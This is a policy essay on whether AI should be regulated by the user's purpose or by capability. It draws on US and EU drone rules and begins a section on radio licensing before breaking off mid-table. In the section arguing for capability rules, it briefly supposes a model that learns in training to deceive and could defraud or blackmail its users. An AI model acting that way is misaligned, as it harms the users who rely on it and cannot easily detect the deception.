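# Regulating AI by purpose of use rather than by capability

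## Purpose, capability and the other things an AI rule can depend on

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence have to decide who owes which duties. Those duties can depend on what a system can do, what job it does, who built it, or why someone is running it. Other fields already have rules based on people's reasons for doing something. Radio authorities, for example, issue different licences to amateurs, experimenters and commercial operators. It is much less clear whether the reason for running an AI system is a good basis for regulating it.

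A model is the trained core of an AI system, a very large file of numbers known as parameters or weights. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify that file. Suppose a hobbyist, a university laboratory and a company all download the same open-weight model. The hobbyist runs it at home to write adventure games, the laboratory studies how it answers questions about viruses, and the company uses it to sort job applications. Their reasons and tasks differ, but the three copies have the same capabilities when run with the same computers and software.

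### Four kinds of rule

A purpose rule makes duties depend on why someone uses a thing, whether for fun, research or pay. Under such a rule, a hobbyist and a laboratory might have no duties while a company has many. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, applies a purpose rule when it exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research.

A capability rule makes duties depend on what a thing can do, or on a measurable stand-in such as a drone's weight or a transmitter's power. Such a rule would apply to all three copies of the model or to none of them. The AI Act also has a capability rule, under which regulators presume that a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

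An application rule covers a task regardless of who performs it or why. One example is Illinois's law against discriminatory AI in hiring, which *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) includes in its survey of state laws. A rule like that covers the company in the example, and it would also cover the university if the university used the model to sort its own applicants.

An entity-based rule puts duties on a developer because of its size or spending. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general models. None of the three downloaders spends anywhere near that much, though the firm that trained the model might.

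### What "regulate use" usually means

A common slogan in the public debate is that governments should regulate the use of AI and leave the models alone. "Use" can refer to an act such as fraud, a task such as hiring, or a motive such as curiosity or profit. People who favour regulating use nearly always mean acts or tasks, so the slogan is mostly not a call for purpose rules, although it sounds like one.

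Perault (2025) wrote *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups and so has a financial interest in how AI is regulated. He notes that American lawmakers put no duties on the development of TCP/IP, the protocol that carries internet traffic, but held people to account for what they did with it. Similarly, someone who kills with a hammer is liable for murder, but no special rules govern how hammers are made. He also argues that a large company can put dozens of lawyers on a compliance problem while a start-up cannot, and that a law on model development would not make a criminal who commits fraud with AI any more liable.

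All of that concerns conduct. Criminal courts do consider a defendant's state of mind, but they look for an intent to kill or defraud and don't much care whether the defendant was an amateur or a professional. The US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews similarly applies to people who trade in fake reviews, however they write them, and not to the makers of language models. Under Perault's approach, the hobbyist, the laboratory and the company would all be held responsible for the same wrong on the same terms.

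The best-known comparison in this debate is with the electric motor. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum in December 2023, calls the motor a technology and the blender or electric car built around it an application. Ng conceded that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but said that either could run the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory or power an armed drone. He concluded that horsepower is a poor measure of risk and that the size of an AI model is no better. Ng is a machine-learning researcher who also has a stake in several AI start-ups, according to the essay *How should AI be regulated?*. The essay quotes a later version of his comparison that adds a dialysis machine and a guided bomb as applications.

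Ng is asking for rules on applications, which don't depend on the operator's motive. A dialysis machine, for example, has to be safe in both a private clinic and a charity hospital. He comes closest to considering motive when he says that a company whose chatbot talks with 100 million people creates far more risk than a research project testing on 100. But the difference in risk comes from the size of the audience, and by his reasoning a research project with 100 million users would be just as worrying.

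The comparison is weaker than it looks. A manufacturer has to build a blender around a motor, and a regulator can find that manufacturer. A general-purpose model needs far less building, so the hobbyist's copy can write a game one day and give medical advice the next with nothing changed except the request. Ng's own list of things worth regulating also includes weapons and biological products, which governments control in large part because of what they can do, whoever owns them.

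Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), argued that if the creators of general-purpose tools are held liable for every misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will create them. He wanted rules for high-risk fields instead, such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

Rules on tasks can still be burdensome. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk management plans and impact assessments wherever AI made a decision that materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans, insurance and the like. Its definition of a decision included the small steps leading to a larger one. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read the text, an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both a plan and an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

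### The argument for looking at capability

Some harms do not depend on anyone's intentions. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that learns during training to deceive people. Its users will generally have little means of detecting this, and they may be the first victims, for instance if the model defrauds or blackmails them. Asking users why they run the model, or what job they have given it, does not reduce the danger. The developer has some chance of finding the fault, and should look for it before release or even during training.

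Timing matters for deliberate misuse as well. A rule on conduct takes effect only after somebody has misused a model. Curl and Rozenshtein say this is too late when nobody can undo the harm or when it arrives faster than any response, as with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Courts also cannot punish attackers who are anonymous or beyond their reach in another country. Responding after the event lets society learn from real harms and adjust the law to fit them, but it does not protect the people harmed first.

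How much weight this deserves depends on how capable the models are. In 2023 Ng could reasonably call most of the catastrophic scenarios hypothetical. Ritchie grants in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that when the Labour Party promised British rules on the most powerful models in 2024, the case for them relied on hypothetical future abilities. He argues that those abilities have now arrived.

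Acting early makes a rule less precise, because a restriction near the start of the supply chain, on chips or on models, affects good and bad uses alike. A rule near the end can restrict one use and spare the rest, provided that somebody is able to monitor uses at scale. Few abilities are harmful in every setting. Curl and Rozenshtein give the production of child sexual abuse material as a clear case of one that is. Their harder case is a model that can discuss virology in detail, which could speed up vaccine research or help somebody build a weapon, "depending on who is using it and why". When knowledge can be used for good or harm, judging a use requires knowing who the user is and what their reasons are, and a purpose rule is an attempt to write those facts into the law.

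A capability rule has its own practical problem because someone has to establish what a model can do, most obviously by testing it. A commentator in Fortune (2026) objects that no regulator could foresee every task, tool and setting a system will meet, including tools created after the regulator certified it, and prefers continuous checks on systems in operation. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and deny that safety is a property of a model at all, since the harm in an output depends on its context. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that developers have a reason not to run a test if a dangerous result would bring them under the law.

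### Training compute as a stand-in

Legislators have mostly avoided these difficulties by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is easier. A training compute threshold is the number of operations above which the law treats a model as capable enough to regulate. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that the total is about six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European threshold.

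The thresholds are based on scaling laws, the observation that a model's performance improves predictably as its developer uses more computation, data and parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call the thresholds simple and clean, though imprecise. At the end of 2024, around 20 models appeared to be over the European threshold of 10²⁵. No known model was over 10²⁶, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government.

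A compute threshold has the advantage of burdening few people. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for one on the ground that only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, they do one or two a year, and everyone below the threshold is free of the burden. Hobbyists and university laboratories usually fall below a high threshold, so in practice it does much of what people want from an exemption for amateurs and academics, without requiring regulators to examine anyone's motives.

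The arrangement works only under two conditions, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Advanced models must need large clusters of chips that the authorities can monitor, and models below the threshold must stay harmless. Developers could undermine the first condition by spreading one training run over many small clusters. The second is already becoming harder to meet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how improving algorithms reduce the computation needed for the same ability each year. It also reports that fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on selected material, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, an amount within reach of a laboratory and sometimes of a hobbyist.

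Computation at the time of use is the larger gap. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better on many tasks the longer it works before answering. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, its much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below 10²⁶ training operations and still beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that none of the European threshold, the revoked American one and the emerging British code accounts for computation at the time of use. In his illustration, an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts.

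How to count training computation is also disputable. Developers train models partly on text that other models have written, and it is unclear whether the total should include the computation used to produce that text. It is also unclear how to count a run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy. There is no agreement on where to set a threshold either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would prohibit all training above a set level of computation, and the highest of these levels, 10²⁷, is a thousand times the lowest, 10²⁴.

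Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, is a newer candidate with similar problems. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for limits on how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. Davidmanheim objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that companies cut text into fragments of different sizes, and smaller fragments are easier to predict, so the raw scores aren't comparable. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more damaging example, which appears in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on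 a Stopping Point* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity), near 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference came from later training, whose effects loss doesn't capture.

Compute thresholds can still be useful. Ansari would keep them as a first screen, an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. That seems about right, but the thresholds are not enough on their own.

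Computation is also only one of the quantities a legislator can use to set a threshold. These quantities fall into four broad kinds, all with precedents outside AI.

| What the line measures | A version for AI | A precedent elsewhere | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Staff or revenue | US firms with at most 10 employees keep fewer injury records | Before training |
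| The cost of the model | Money or computation spent on training | US factories need air permits above a set tonnage of pollution | As an estimate, before training |
| The model itself | Scores on tests such as finding software flaws | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
| The impact | Number of users | Stricter EU duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users | After release |

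The kinds also differ in how easily an outsider can check the figure. A data centre operator can confirm how much computation a customer used, and a second laboratory can repeat a test, but the developer of a downloadable model may not know how many people run it. The table omits motive because it is a fact about the user, and it is harder to check than anything listed.

### Five questions for a purpose rule

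Rules based on purpose can go wrong in ways that rules based on weight or computation cannot. The following questions cover most of these problems and apply to drones and radios as well as to AI models.

1. Can an official observe the purpose? An inspector can put a drone on a scale. The hobbyist's reason for running a model is not in the file, so the inspector has to go by outward signs such as an invoice, an advertisement or a university address. Curl and Rozenshtein put a similar question first in their test of whether a rule is enforceable, ahead of who will enforce it and whether the penalty deters. Self-assessment is a weak substitute. New York City left employers to judge for themselves whether its law on automated hiring tools covered them. Most published nothing, and outsiders could not tell which of them were breaking the law and which were outside it.

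2. Does purpose track risk? People favour lighter duties for amateurs and academics for two reasons that are easy to run together: their activity may be less dangerous, or they may be unable to afford the paperwork. Only the first has anything to do with risk. Of the three parties who downloaded the model, the laboratory asking it about viruses may well be doing the most hazardous work, and the company sorting applications affects the most strangers.

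3. What does misdeclaration gain, and what does it risk? Misdeclaration means claiming a purpose with lighter duties than the real one. Say the false claim saves an amount S, the chance of detection is p and the fine is F. A purely calculating person lies whenever S is greater than p × F. If the lighter duties save $200,000 and the fine is $1 million, officials have to catch at least one liar in five to make honesty pay. Research on crime suggests that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, so a larger F is a poor remedy for a small p. And p is small wherever the answer to the first question is no.

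4. What happens to research? Rules can have a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful and useful work because a rule makes it costly or legally uncertain. A research exemption, a clause that frees an activity from a rule because its purpose is research, is the usual protection. It brings an uncertainty of its own at the edges. A laboratory with an industrial sponsor may not know which side of the clause it is on, and a cautious university lawyer will assume the worse one.

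5. What happens when the purpose changes after release? The hobbyist starts selling the games. The laboratory founds a company. A business builds a product on a model that its authors published for other researchers. A purpose can change overnight and leave no trace in the file, so the rule needs someone who will notice the change and a duty that begins at that moment. With a downloaded model, the person best placed to notice is usually the one who would have to start complying.

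## Drones: the hobby exception in the United States and its absence in Europe

The United States and the European Union regulate the same small drones, often identical models from the Chinese manufacturer DJI. American pilots' duties depend on why they fly, while European aviation law almost completely ignores motive. The danger is also simple, which makes the two systems easy to compare. A drone can fall on somebody or hit an aircraft, and the force of the collision is the same whether or not the pilot is earning money.

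### Part 107 and the hobby exception

Part 107, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in June 2016, is the default American regulation for drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Pilots must be at least 16 years old and hold a remote pilot certificate, which requires a supervised test that costs about $175. They must keep the drone in sight and below 400 feet, except near tall structures, unless the FAA grants a waiver. The agency had issued more than 493,000 certificates by December 2025, according to its 2026 compendium of drone forecasts.

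Congress created the present exception for hobbyists in 2018. It is section 44809 of title 49, the U.S. Code's *Exception for limited recreational operations of unmanned aircraft*, and it frees a pilot from the certificate if the flight meets eight conditions:

1. The pilot flies strictly for recreational purposes.
2. The pilot follows the safety guidelines of a community-based organisation, in practice usually a model flying association.
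3. The pilot, or an observer standing nearby, keeps the drone in sight.
4. The drone gives way to crewed aircraft.
5. In controlled airspace, which is mostly near airports, the pilot gets permission first.
6. Elsewhere the drone stays below 400 feet.
7. The pilot has passed a basic safety test.
8. The owner has registered and marked the drone.

The safety test is free and online, and a pass is valid for life. Only the first condition concerns the pilot's motive. The others restrict where or how high the drone may fly, or require the pilot to have some knowledge, and several repeat Part 107 almost word for word.

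A flight that breaks any of the eight conditions falls under Part 107, as the FAA's *Exception for Limited Recreational Operations of Unmanned Aircraft* (2019) explained when the agency put the exception into effect. A hobbyist who flies a drone to 500 feet has therefore broken the height limit and also flown without the required pilot's certificate.

The FAA's current guidance is a circular, *Exception for Limited Recreational Operations of Unmanned Aircraft* (June 2025). It is not legally binding, but it shows how inspectors will read the statute. They decide the purpose flight by flight, and a pilot may not combine recreation and business in one flight. If a pilot spends ten minutes enjoying the view and then photographs a roof for a client, the whole flight counts as business. If the pilot lands before starting on the roof, the first ten minutes count as recreation.

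An unpaid flight does not automatically qualify for the hobby exception, though many people assume it does. According to the FAA's web page for beginners, *Recreational Flyers & Community-Based Organizations*, a parent who photographs a high school football game for the school's website needs to follow Part 107, and so does a volunteer who surveys a coastline for a charity. The agency advises anyone in doubt to assume that Part 107 applies.

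Many pilots seem to have taken that advice. In the agency's survey for 2025, 26.7% of the operators registered under Part 107 had flown only for fun that year. The FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2024* (2024) gave a figure of 36%, but the agency changed its sampling between the two surveys, so the fall may not be real. Some of these people probably hoped for paid work that never came. But a Part 107 certificate also covers recreational flights, so the purpose rule no longer matters to these pilots, though they had to take a test they did not strictly need.

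### How research became recreation

Congress first exempted model aircraft in 2012, for flights that were strictly for hobby or recreation. Part 107 did not exist yet, so everybody else needed individual permission. In June 2014 the FAA published its interpretation of the law, which did not count a flight as a hobby if it furthered a business or was incidental to one.

Thirty professors, including researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Michigan, wrote to the agency the following month. Paul Voss, an engineer at Smith College in Massachusetts, organised the letter. They complained that "a 10-year-old hobbyist can freely fly model aircraft" while scientists could not use the same technology in the same places, according to CBS News' *Professors say FAA drone rules would hamper science*. Public universities could apply for permission, but private ones such as Smith could not. Voss added that the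 application was so burdensome, and the permission so restrictive, that public universities often found applying not worth the trouble.

This testimony comes from people with an interest in the outcome, and nobody seems to have counted the studies that never took place. But the legal contrast was real, and the professors only had to show that they were no more dangerous than the child.

The FAA tried to fix the problem by interpreting the hobby exception. In *Educational Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, a memo from its legal office, Govan and Griffith (2016) concluded that a student who flies a drone as part of a course is engaged in a hobby. They considered the objection that the course leads to a degree and the degree to a job, but found the link "too attenuated". But because professors are paid to do research, their research flights counted as work, and so did a student's flights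 for that research, whether or not the student was paid.

Under the hobby exception, a lecturer could briefly take the controls to keep a student's drone from crashing. A lecturer could also do a little flying in an engineering course, where students flew mainly to test what they had built. The same lecturer could not do so in a course that taught people to fly drones, because flying was then the point of the job. A student could even be the lecturer's paid research assistant and remain a hobbyist, provided that the flight fulfilled a course requirement. Each of these distinctions follows fairly sensibly from the one before, but none depends on whether the drone might hit someone.

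The FAA issued Part 107 a month later, which removed the worst of the difficulty because a professor could now take a test and fly. In 2018 Congress declared that a university's educational and research flights, including those for federally sponsored research, count as recreational under section 44809. Congress added elementary and secondary schools in 2024, a change that the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the main model flying association, welcomed in *2024 FAA Reauthorization Bill Passed* (2024).

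The law now treats a salaried professor flying a drone on a federal grant as a recreational flyer. Congress wanted to spare universities from Part 107, so it put them in the recreational category, which carries light duties. This is easier to administer than the 2016 memo because the definition covers research uses that the institution has approved. An inspector can ask for a letter from the university instead of having to determine the professor's purpose.

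The definition does not cover independent scientists, museums or company laboratories, so they need a certificate for an identical flight. Company-funded research at a university is harder to classify. The university's approval suggests that the exception applies, but the 2025 circular excludes any flight "in furtherance of a business". The FAA leaves such conflicts to case-by-case judgement, and the cautious choice is again to follow Part 107.

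### Proving why somebody flew

In March 2015 an FAA inspector in Tampa, Florida, sent a warning letter to Jayson Hanes, who had posted drone videos on YouTube. Because YouTube carried advertisements, the inspector concluded that Hanes appeared to be flying commercially. Hanes told the press that he flew only as a hobby and had earned "less than a dollar", according to National Law Review's *Revenue From Drone Videos Could Convert Hobbyists Into Commercial Operators* (2015). The inspector had some basis for the claim, because the FAA's rulings about crewed aircraft had long treated anything of value as payment, including free flying time and even goodwill. Under that standard, a few cents of advertising income could make a hobbyist a commercial operator.

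The FAA backed down and told its inspectors that an online video might be a clue to illegal flying but could not be the sole basis for enforcement, as reported in AVweb's *FAA Backs Off On UAS Videos* (UAS, for unmanned aircraft system, is the official term for a drone and its controls). Posting a video did not automatically make a flight commercial either. This was fair to people like Hanes, but inspectors then needed other evidence.

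The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed inspectors at 11 of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) 78 district offices for its 2019 report GAO-20-29. The offices were not a representative sample, but inspectors at all 11 said that the nature of drones makes evidence hard to gather. A small drone can take off from almost anywhere, radar usually misses it, and the pilot may be gone before anyone arrives. Inspectors cannot continue an investigation without the pilot's name. They could not search the drone registry themselves and had to ask one of roughly 15 special agents to do it. Some said their strongest evidence came from social media, but the FAA had not given them clear direction on how to use it.

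Between October 2015 and October 2018 the district offices recorded about 5,500 drone "occurrences" and completed about 570 actions. About 470 of the actions were educational, such as counselling a pilot on the spot, and only 51 ended in civil penalties, which ranged from $250 to $55,000. Occurrences include general enquiries, so the ratio of actions to occurrences is not a success rate. The figures also cover every sort of violation, not just false claims about purpose, and they predate the present exception. Still, 51 penalties in three years is very few for a country that then had about 1.5 million small drones.

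A pilot who considered only the money would therefore never take the test. If lying about a business flight saves only the $175 fee, a $250 penalty deters the lie when the chance of paying it exceeds 70%, and a $55,000 penalty deters it when the chance exceeds about 0.3%. Congress has since raised the maximum to $75,000 per violation, which lowers that threshold to about 0.2%. Nearly half a million people hold the certificate anyway, probably more because clients and insurers want to see it than because of the FAA's inspectors.

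Inspectors at one office told GAO that registered operators had also reported competitors for photographing property without registering under Part 107, and that those reports were good enough to open investigations. Enforcement is easier in property photography because the agent has to publish the pictures to sell the house, and a competitor can see whose they are. Someone who runs a downloaded AI model at home for a paying client may publish nothing for a competitor to see.

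Better tracking still does not reliably show why someone is flying a drone. ASSURE, an alliance of universities that does research for the FAA, placed sensors near several airports, mostly in Indiana and Florida, and recorded thousands of flights from late 2023 to late 2024. In *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), the researchers tried to infer what some of the pilots were doing. Repeated flights over a gravel yard looked like someone measuring stockpiles. Loose curves above a shopping centre car park looked like recreation, though the researchers called this inconclusive. Near a hospital heliport in Columbus, Indiana, they found straight, orderly tracks that seemed purposeful, but they could not tell what the purpose was. A police officer who watches a drone for two minutes has less information than these aviation specialists, who had detailed flight tracks.

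### Registration and Remote ID

For drones above 250 grams, the two main tools for finding a pilot, registration and Remote ID, apply to hobby and business flights alike. Remote ID is a radio signal that works like a number plate. The drone broadcasts an identifier, its position, height and speed, the time, and the location of its controls or take-off point, but not the purpose of the flight. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the FAA and authorised police and security staff can match the identifier to a person.

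The rules again depend on purpose for drones under 250 grams. A hobbyist does not have to register one or broadcast Remote ID, but a business that flies the same drone under Part 107 must do both.

In the United States, the hobby registry counts people and the Part 107 registry counts aircraft, so the figures are easy to misread. Hobbyists had made more than 1.66 million registrations from the system's opening in 2015 to the end of 2025, but most had lapsed. For its 2025 estimates, the FAA counted about 323,000 hobbyists. It estimates that they have between 0.41 and 1.93 million active drones, with a best guess near 1.6 million. The Part 107 registry held 424,516 aircraft and was growing by almost 2,000 a month, while the hobby registry was shrinking by about 2,900 a month.

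Rules that apply regardless of motive also depend on people obeying them, and many apparently do not. In April 2025, a year after the FAA began fully enforcing its Remote ID requirement, half of Part 107 registrations and 30.5% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, according to figures the FAA gave ASSURE. These are shares of registrations, not flights. Some registered drones go unused, and hobbyists may legally fly without the signal at 2,655 designated sites, most of them used by clubs. The lower recreational figure is therefore weak evidence that hobbyists are less law-abiding.

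Business users also have compliance problems. In December 2025, Jonathan Rupprecht, an aviation lawyer, checked a separate FAA registry that includes heavy drones such as crop sprayers. Rupprecht Law reports that 4,612 of 7,459 aircraft, or 61.8%, appeared not to comply with Remote ID, because their serial numbers matched neither an approved drone nor an approved add-on transmitter. He looked at four makes that he deals with every day, chosen off the top of his head, and some of his totals differ slightly from one line to the next. A wrong serial number on a form also doesn't prove that a drone flew without a signal. But these are expensive working machines with professional owners, so ignorance among hobbyists can't explain the mismatches.

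Rupprecht thinks the duty should fall on manufacturers instead of buyers. If the manufacturer had not built in an approved signal, buyers were supposed to add a transmitter and register it, but only 18 of about 4,600 had done so. He believes most buyers assume that the manufacturer took care of everything. He wants the FAA to refuse to approve a drone model until its manufacturer complies. The Federal Communications Commission took a similar approach when it penalised a seller of drone video transmitters. Regulators can enforce a rule about equipment against a few dozen manufacturers before any drone is sold, but they can enforce a rule about purpose only against the pilot.

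Manufacturers can also remove a safeguard, as DJI did in the United States in early 2025 when it dropped geofencing, a feature designed to keep its drones out of restricted areas. ASSURE's researchers worry that more drones will now stray into protected airspace.

A Remote ID signal is also of no use unless someone receives it. GAO's *Drones* (2024) reports that the police agencies GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how they might use it. By January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users look up registrations, and in March it demonstrated an application to police at a conference. A companion app from the Department of Homeland Security was due in August 2025, but the auditors still listed it as open in 2026.

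### Europe's rules on weight, place and distance

The European rules are in Commission Implementing Regulation 2019/947, which has applied since 31 December 2020. It divides flights into three categories by risk.

Flights in the open category need no permission. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay in the pilot's sight and keep within 120 metres (about 400 feet) of the ground. It may not fly over crowds, drop anything or carry dangerous goods. A flight outside those limits usually falls into the specific category, where the operator needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment or, in some standard situations, files a declaration instead. The certified category is for the most dangerous flights, such as those carrying passengers, and its rules resemble those for airlines.

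In the specific category, most operators use a method called SORA, for specific operations risk assessment. They start from the drone's size and speed and how many people live below the route, then score the chance of meeting other aircraft and lower the assessed risk for precautions such as a parachute. The result is one of six levels, which determines how much proof of safety the authority will want. The assessment doesn't consider motive, so a hobbyist who wants to fly out of sight goes through the same process as a delivery company.

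Most people never leave the open category, where the main duties depend on the drone's class. A companion regulation, 2019/945, defines the classes.

| Class | Limit on the drone | Distance from people not involved | What the pilot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Less than 250 g | May pass over individuals, never crowds | Read the manual |
| C1 | Less than 900 g, or less than 80 joules delivered to a head | Must not plan to fly over anyone | Pass a basic online exam |
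| C2 | Less than 4 kg | 30 m, or 5 m in a low-speed mode | Pass a further written exam to fly this close |
| C3 and C4 | Less than 25 kg | Nobody in the area, and 150 m from built-up areas | Pass the basic online exam |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafted the scheme, explained in a December 2015 opinion that it ignored motive because the same drone may fly commercially one day and privately the next, with the same risk to people not involved in the flight. The 2019 regulation therefore bases its duties on the nature of the operation, the drone's characteristics and where it flies.

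The table includes weight because it roughly indicates how badly a falling drone would hurt somebody. Impact energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so speed matters more than weight, but weight is easier to measure.

In February 2024, ASSURE's sensors happened to record a crash that shows how rough a guide weight is to danger. A DJI Mini 3 weighing about 249 grams hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis at 658 feet and fell to the street, reaching 29.5 metres per second. Its energy at that speed was ½ × 0.249 × 29.5², or about 108 joules. That exceeds the 80-joule threshold for class C1, although the drone is light enough for C0, the lightest class. A person's head would have absorbed less than that, because a plastic drone breaks and glances off. An 899-gram drone at the same speed would have about 391 joules, and it would qualify for C1 on weight alone, without an impact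 test.

Manufacturers deliberately build drones that weigh 249 grams, just under the 250-gram threshold, much as an AI developer might stop a training run just short of a compute threshold. The drone is at least lighter as a result, so avoiding the threshold partly achieves the regulator's aim.

The limits in the table do not account for cameras. A European operator has to register if the drone weighs 250 grams or more, or if it is not a toy and carries a sensor that can capture personal data. Most small drones with cameras therefore need a registered operator, even if they weigh less than 250 grams. Here too the duty depends on what the drone can do, so a hobbyist who promises never to film people still has to register.

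Europe makes one concession to hobbyists. Under article 16 of the regulation, a national authority may give a model aircraft club its own authorisation, with conditions that differ from the ordinary ones. The club has to teach its members the conditions, help them reach a minimum standard and act when one of them breaks the rules. The regulation defines such a club by its purpose, which is leisure flying, displays, sport or competition. The concession therefore depends on purpose, but on the purpose of an organisation with a constitution and a membership list. The European Commission justified the treatment by citing the good safety record of club flying.

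The American rules have a similar provision. A hobbyist may fly a model heavier than 55 pounds only from an approved fixed site and under a recognised organisation's standards. Club flyers also differ from other hobbyists in how often and where they fly. In the FAA's 2025 survey, people who flew model aircraft but not drones made an average of 143 flights a year, 120 of them at flying sites. People who flew only drones averaged 26 flights, 3 of them at flying sites. It is much easier to check whether someone is flying at a club's site than to check their purpose.

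### One drone, one field, three flights

A hypothetical pilot flies a 900-gram drone about 60 metres above an empty field, 300 metres from the nearest house and away from any airport, and keeps it in sight. On Monday she flies for fun. On Tuesday she photographs crops for her university thesis, with the university's approval. On Wednesday an estate agent pays her to photograph the same field, which is for sale.

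| Flight | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| For fun | Hobby exception: free online test, registration, Remote ID | Open category: operator registration, online exam, 120 m limit |
| For a thesis | Hobby exception, because the university approved it | The same |
| For an estate agent | Part 107: pilot certificate, registration of this drone, Remote ID | The same |

In Europe, her drone misses the C1 weight limit because it weighs exactly 900 grams and the rule requires less than 900. It would have to qualify on impact energy instead. Its class makes no difference over this field, because she is far enough from houses to fly under the conditions for heavier drones, as long as nobody wanders in. If the agent wants pictures of a village street, the class matters a great deal, but it would matter just as much if she were filming the street for her own amusement.

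The legal status of Tuesday's flight in the United States depends on the year, even with the same drone over the same field. In July 2014, a student at a private university had no practical way to make the flight legally as research. Under the memo of May 2016, it was a hobby if it was her own coursework, and work if the data went to her supervisor's project. From August 2016, she could make it under Part 107 with a certificate. Since October 2018, it has been recreational.

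Suppose the agent doesn't hire her on Wednesday but sees Monday's video online and offers her $50 for it. Whether Monday's flight was recreational depends on what she intended at take-off, and the only evidence of that is her word. In Europe, the aviation authority has no reason to ask about her purpose. The data protection authority might, because EU privacy law exempts purely personal activities, and an agent's marketing is not one.

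The drawback of Europe's simpler system is that a hobbyist has to sit the same exam as a professional. The American system can produce stranger results for very light and very heavy drones. Somebody who sells photographs from a 249-gram drone needs a pilot's certificate, while a hobbyist with a 24-kilogram model needs only the free test. Under the European rules, the photographer has to read the manual and register, and the owner of the heavy model has to stay at least 150 metres from built-up areas.

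### Are hobby flights safer?

The hobby exception would be easier to defend if recreational flights caused less harm than business flights. There appears to be no published accident rate per flight hour that separates the two, and none that compares the United States with Europe on the same basis. The FAA doesn't require small-drone pilots to report their flights, so it doesn't know the total hours flown, which any such rate requires. In 2019 it told GAO that it knew of no deaths and very few injuries from small drones since Part 107 came out, so there were few accidents to compare.

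The scattered evidence is mixed. *Drones Flying Too High, FAA-backed Study Finds* (2025), in the trade publication Aviation International News, reports that 781 of the 6,037 flights in ASSURE's data went above 500 feet, and that the researchers thought these were probably recreational. If they were right, hobbyists' drones are the most likely to encounter light aircraft. But the sensors detect only drones that broadcast Remote ID, a business may have permission to fly higher, and the researchers again inferred the purpose of the flights.

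The clearest accident in the same report apparently involved business use. In December 2023, a drone hit a sightseeing helicopter carrying three passengers at Daytona Beach, Florida. The helicopter's pilot landed safely, with about $60,000 of damage to the main rotor blade. The drone's operator had allegedly been recording video for a construction company. They collided at roughly 180 to 200 feet, well below the height limit for both hobby and commercial drone pilots.

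Businesses also spend far more time in the air. Part 107 operators who did any non-recreational flying averaged 206 such flights in 2025, at 24 minutes each, while hobbyists who flew only drones averaged 26 flights of 18 minutes. Multiplying the averages gives about 82 hours a year against 8. Business flights were also slightly higher, averaging 224 feet against 187. A professional could be several times safer per hour and still cause more accidents in a year, which is an argument for giving professionals a harder test. That argument depends on hours flown, though, and a keen hobbyist can fly as much as a business does.

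ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, a summary of the follow-up study, describes most flights as low, slow, short and close to the pilot, which generally limits the risk. The problems it identifies are flights near heliports and flights above the height limits the FAA sets for each square of the map around an airport. Pilots often don't know a heliport is there, because many are among city buildings and the standard aviation charts leave them out. ASSURE recommends adding them to the charts.

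## Radio: hobby, experimental and commercial licences

Two nearby transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other. How badly depends on their power, how far apart they are and how long they transmit. A casual chat can stop a dispatcher from reaching her driver just as a business call can. Even so, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio in the United States, has long based rules on why people transmit. It has banned hobby talk on one set of frequencies and business on another, and it opens many more to people running experiments.

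| Licence | Permitted purpose | How to get it | Identification on the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens Band, early 1970s | Business and necessary personal messages | Fill in a form and pay $20 for five years | Call sign, which many operators left out |
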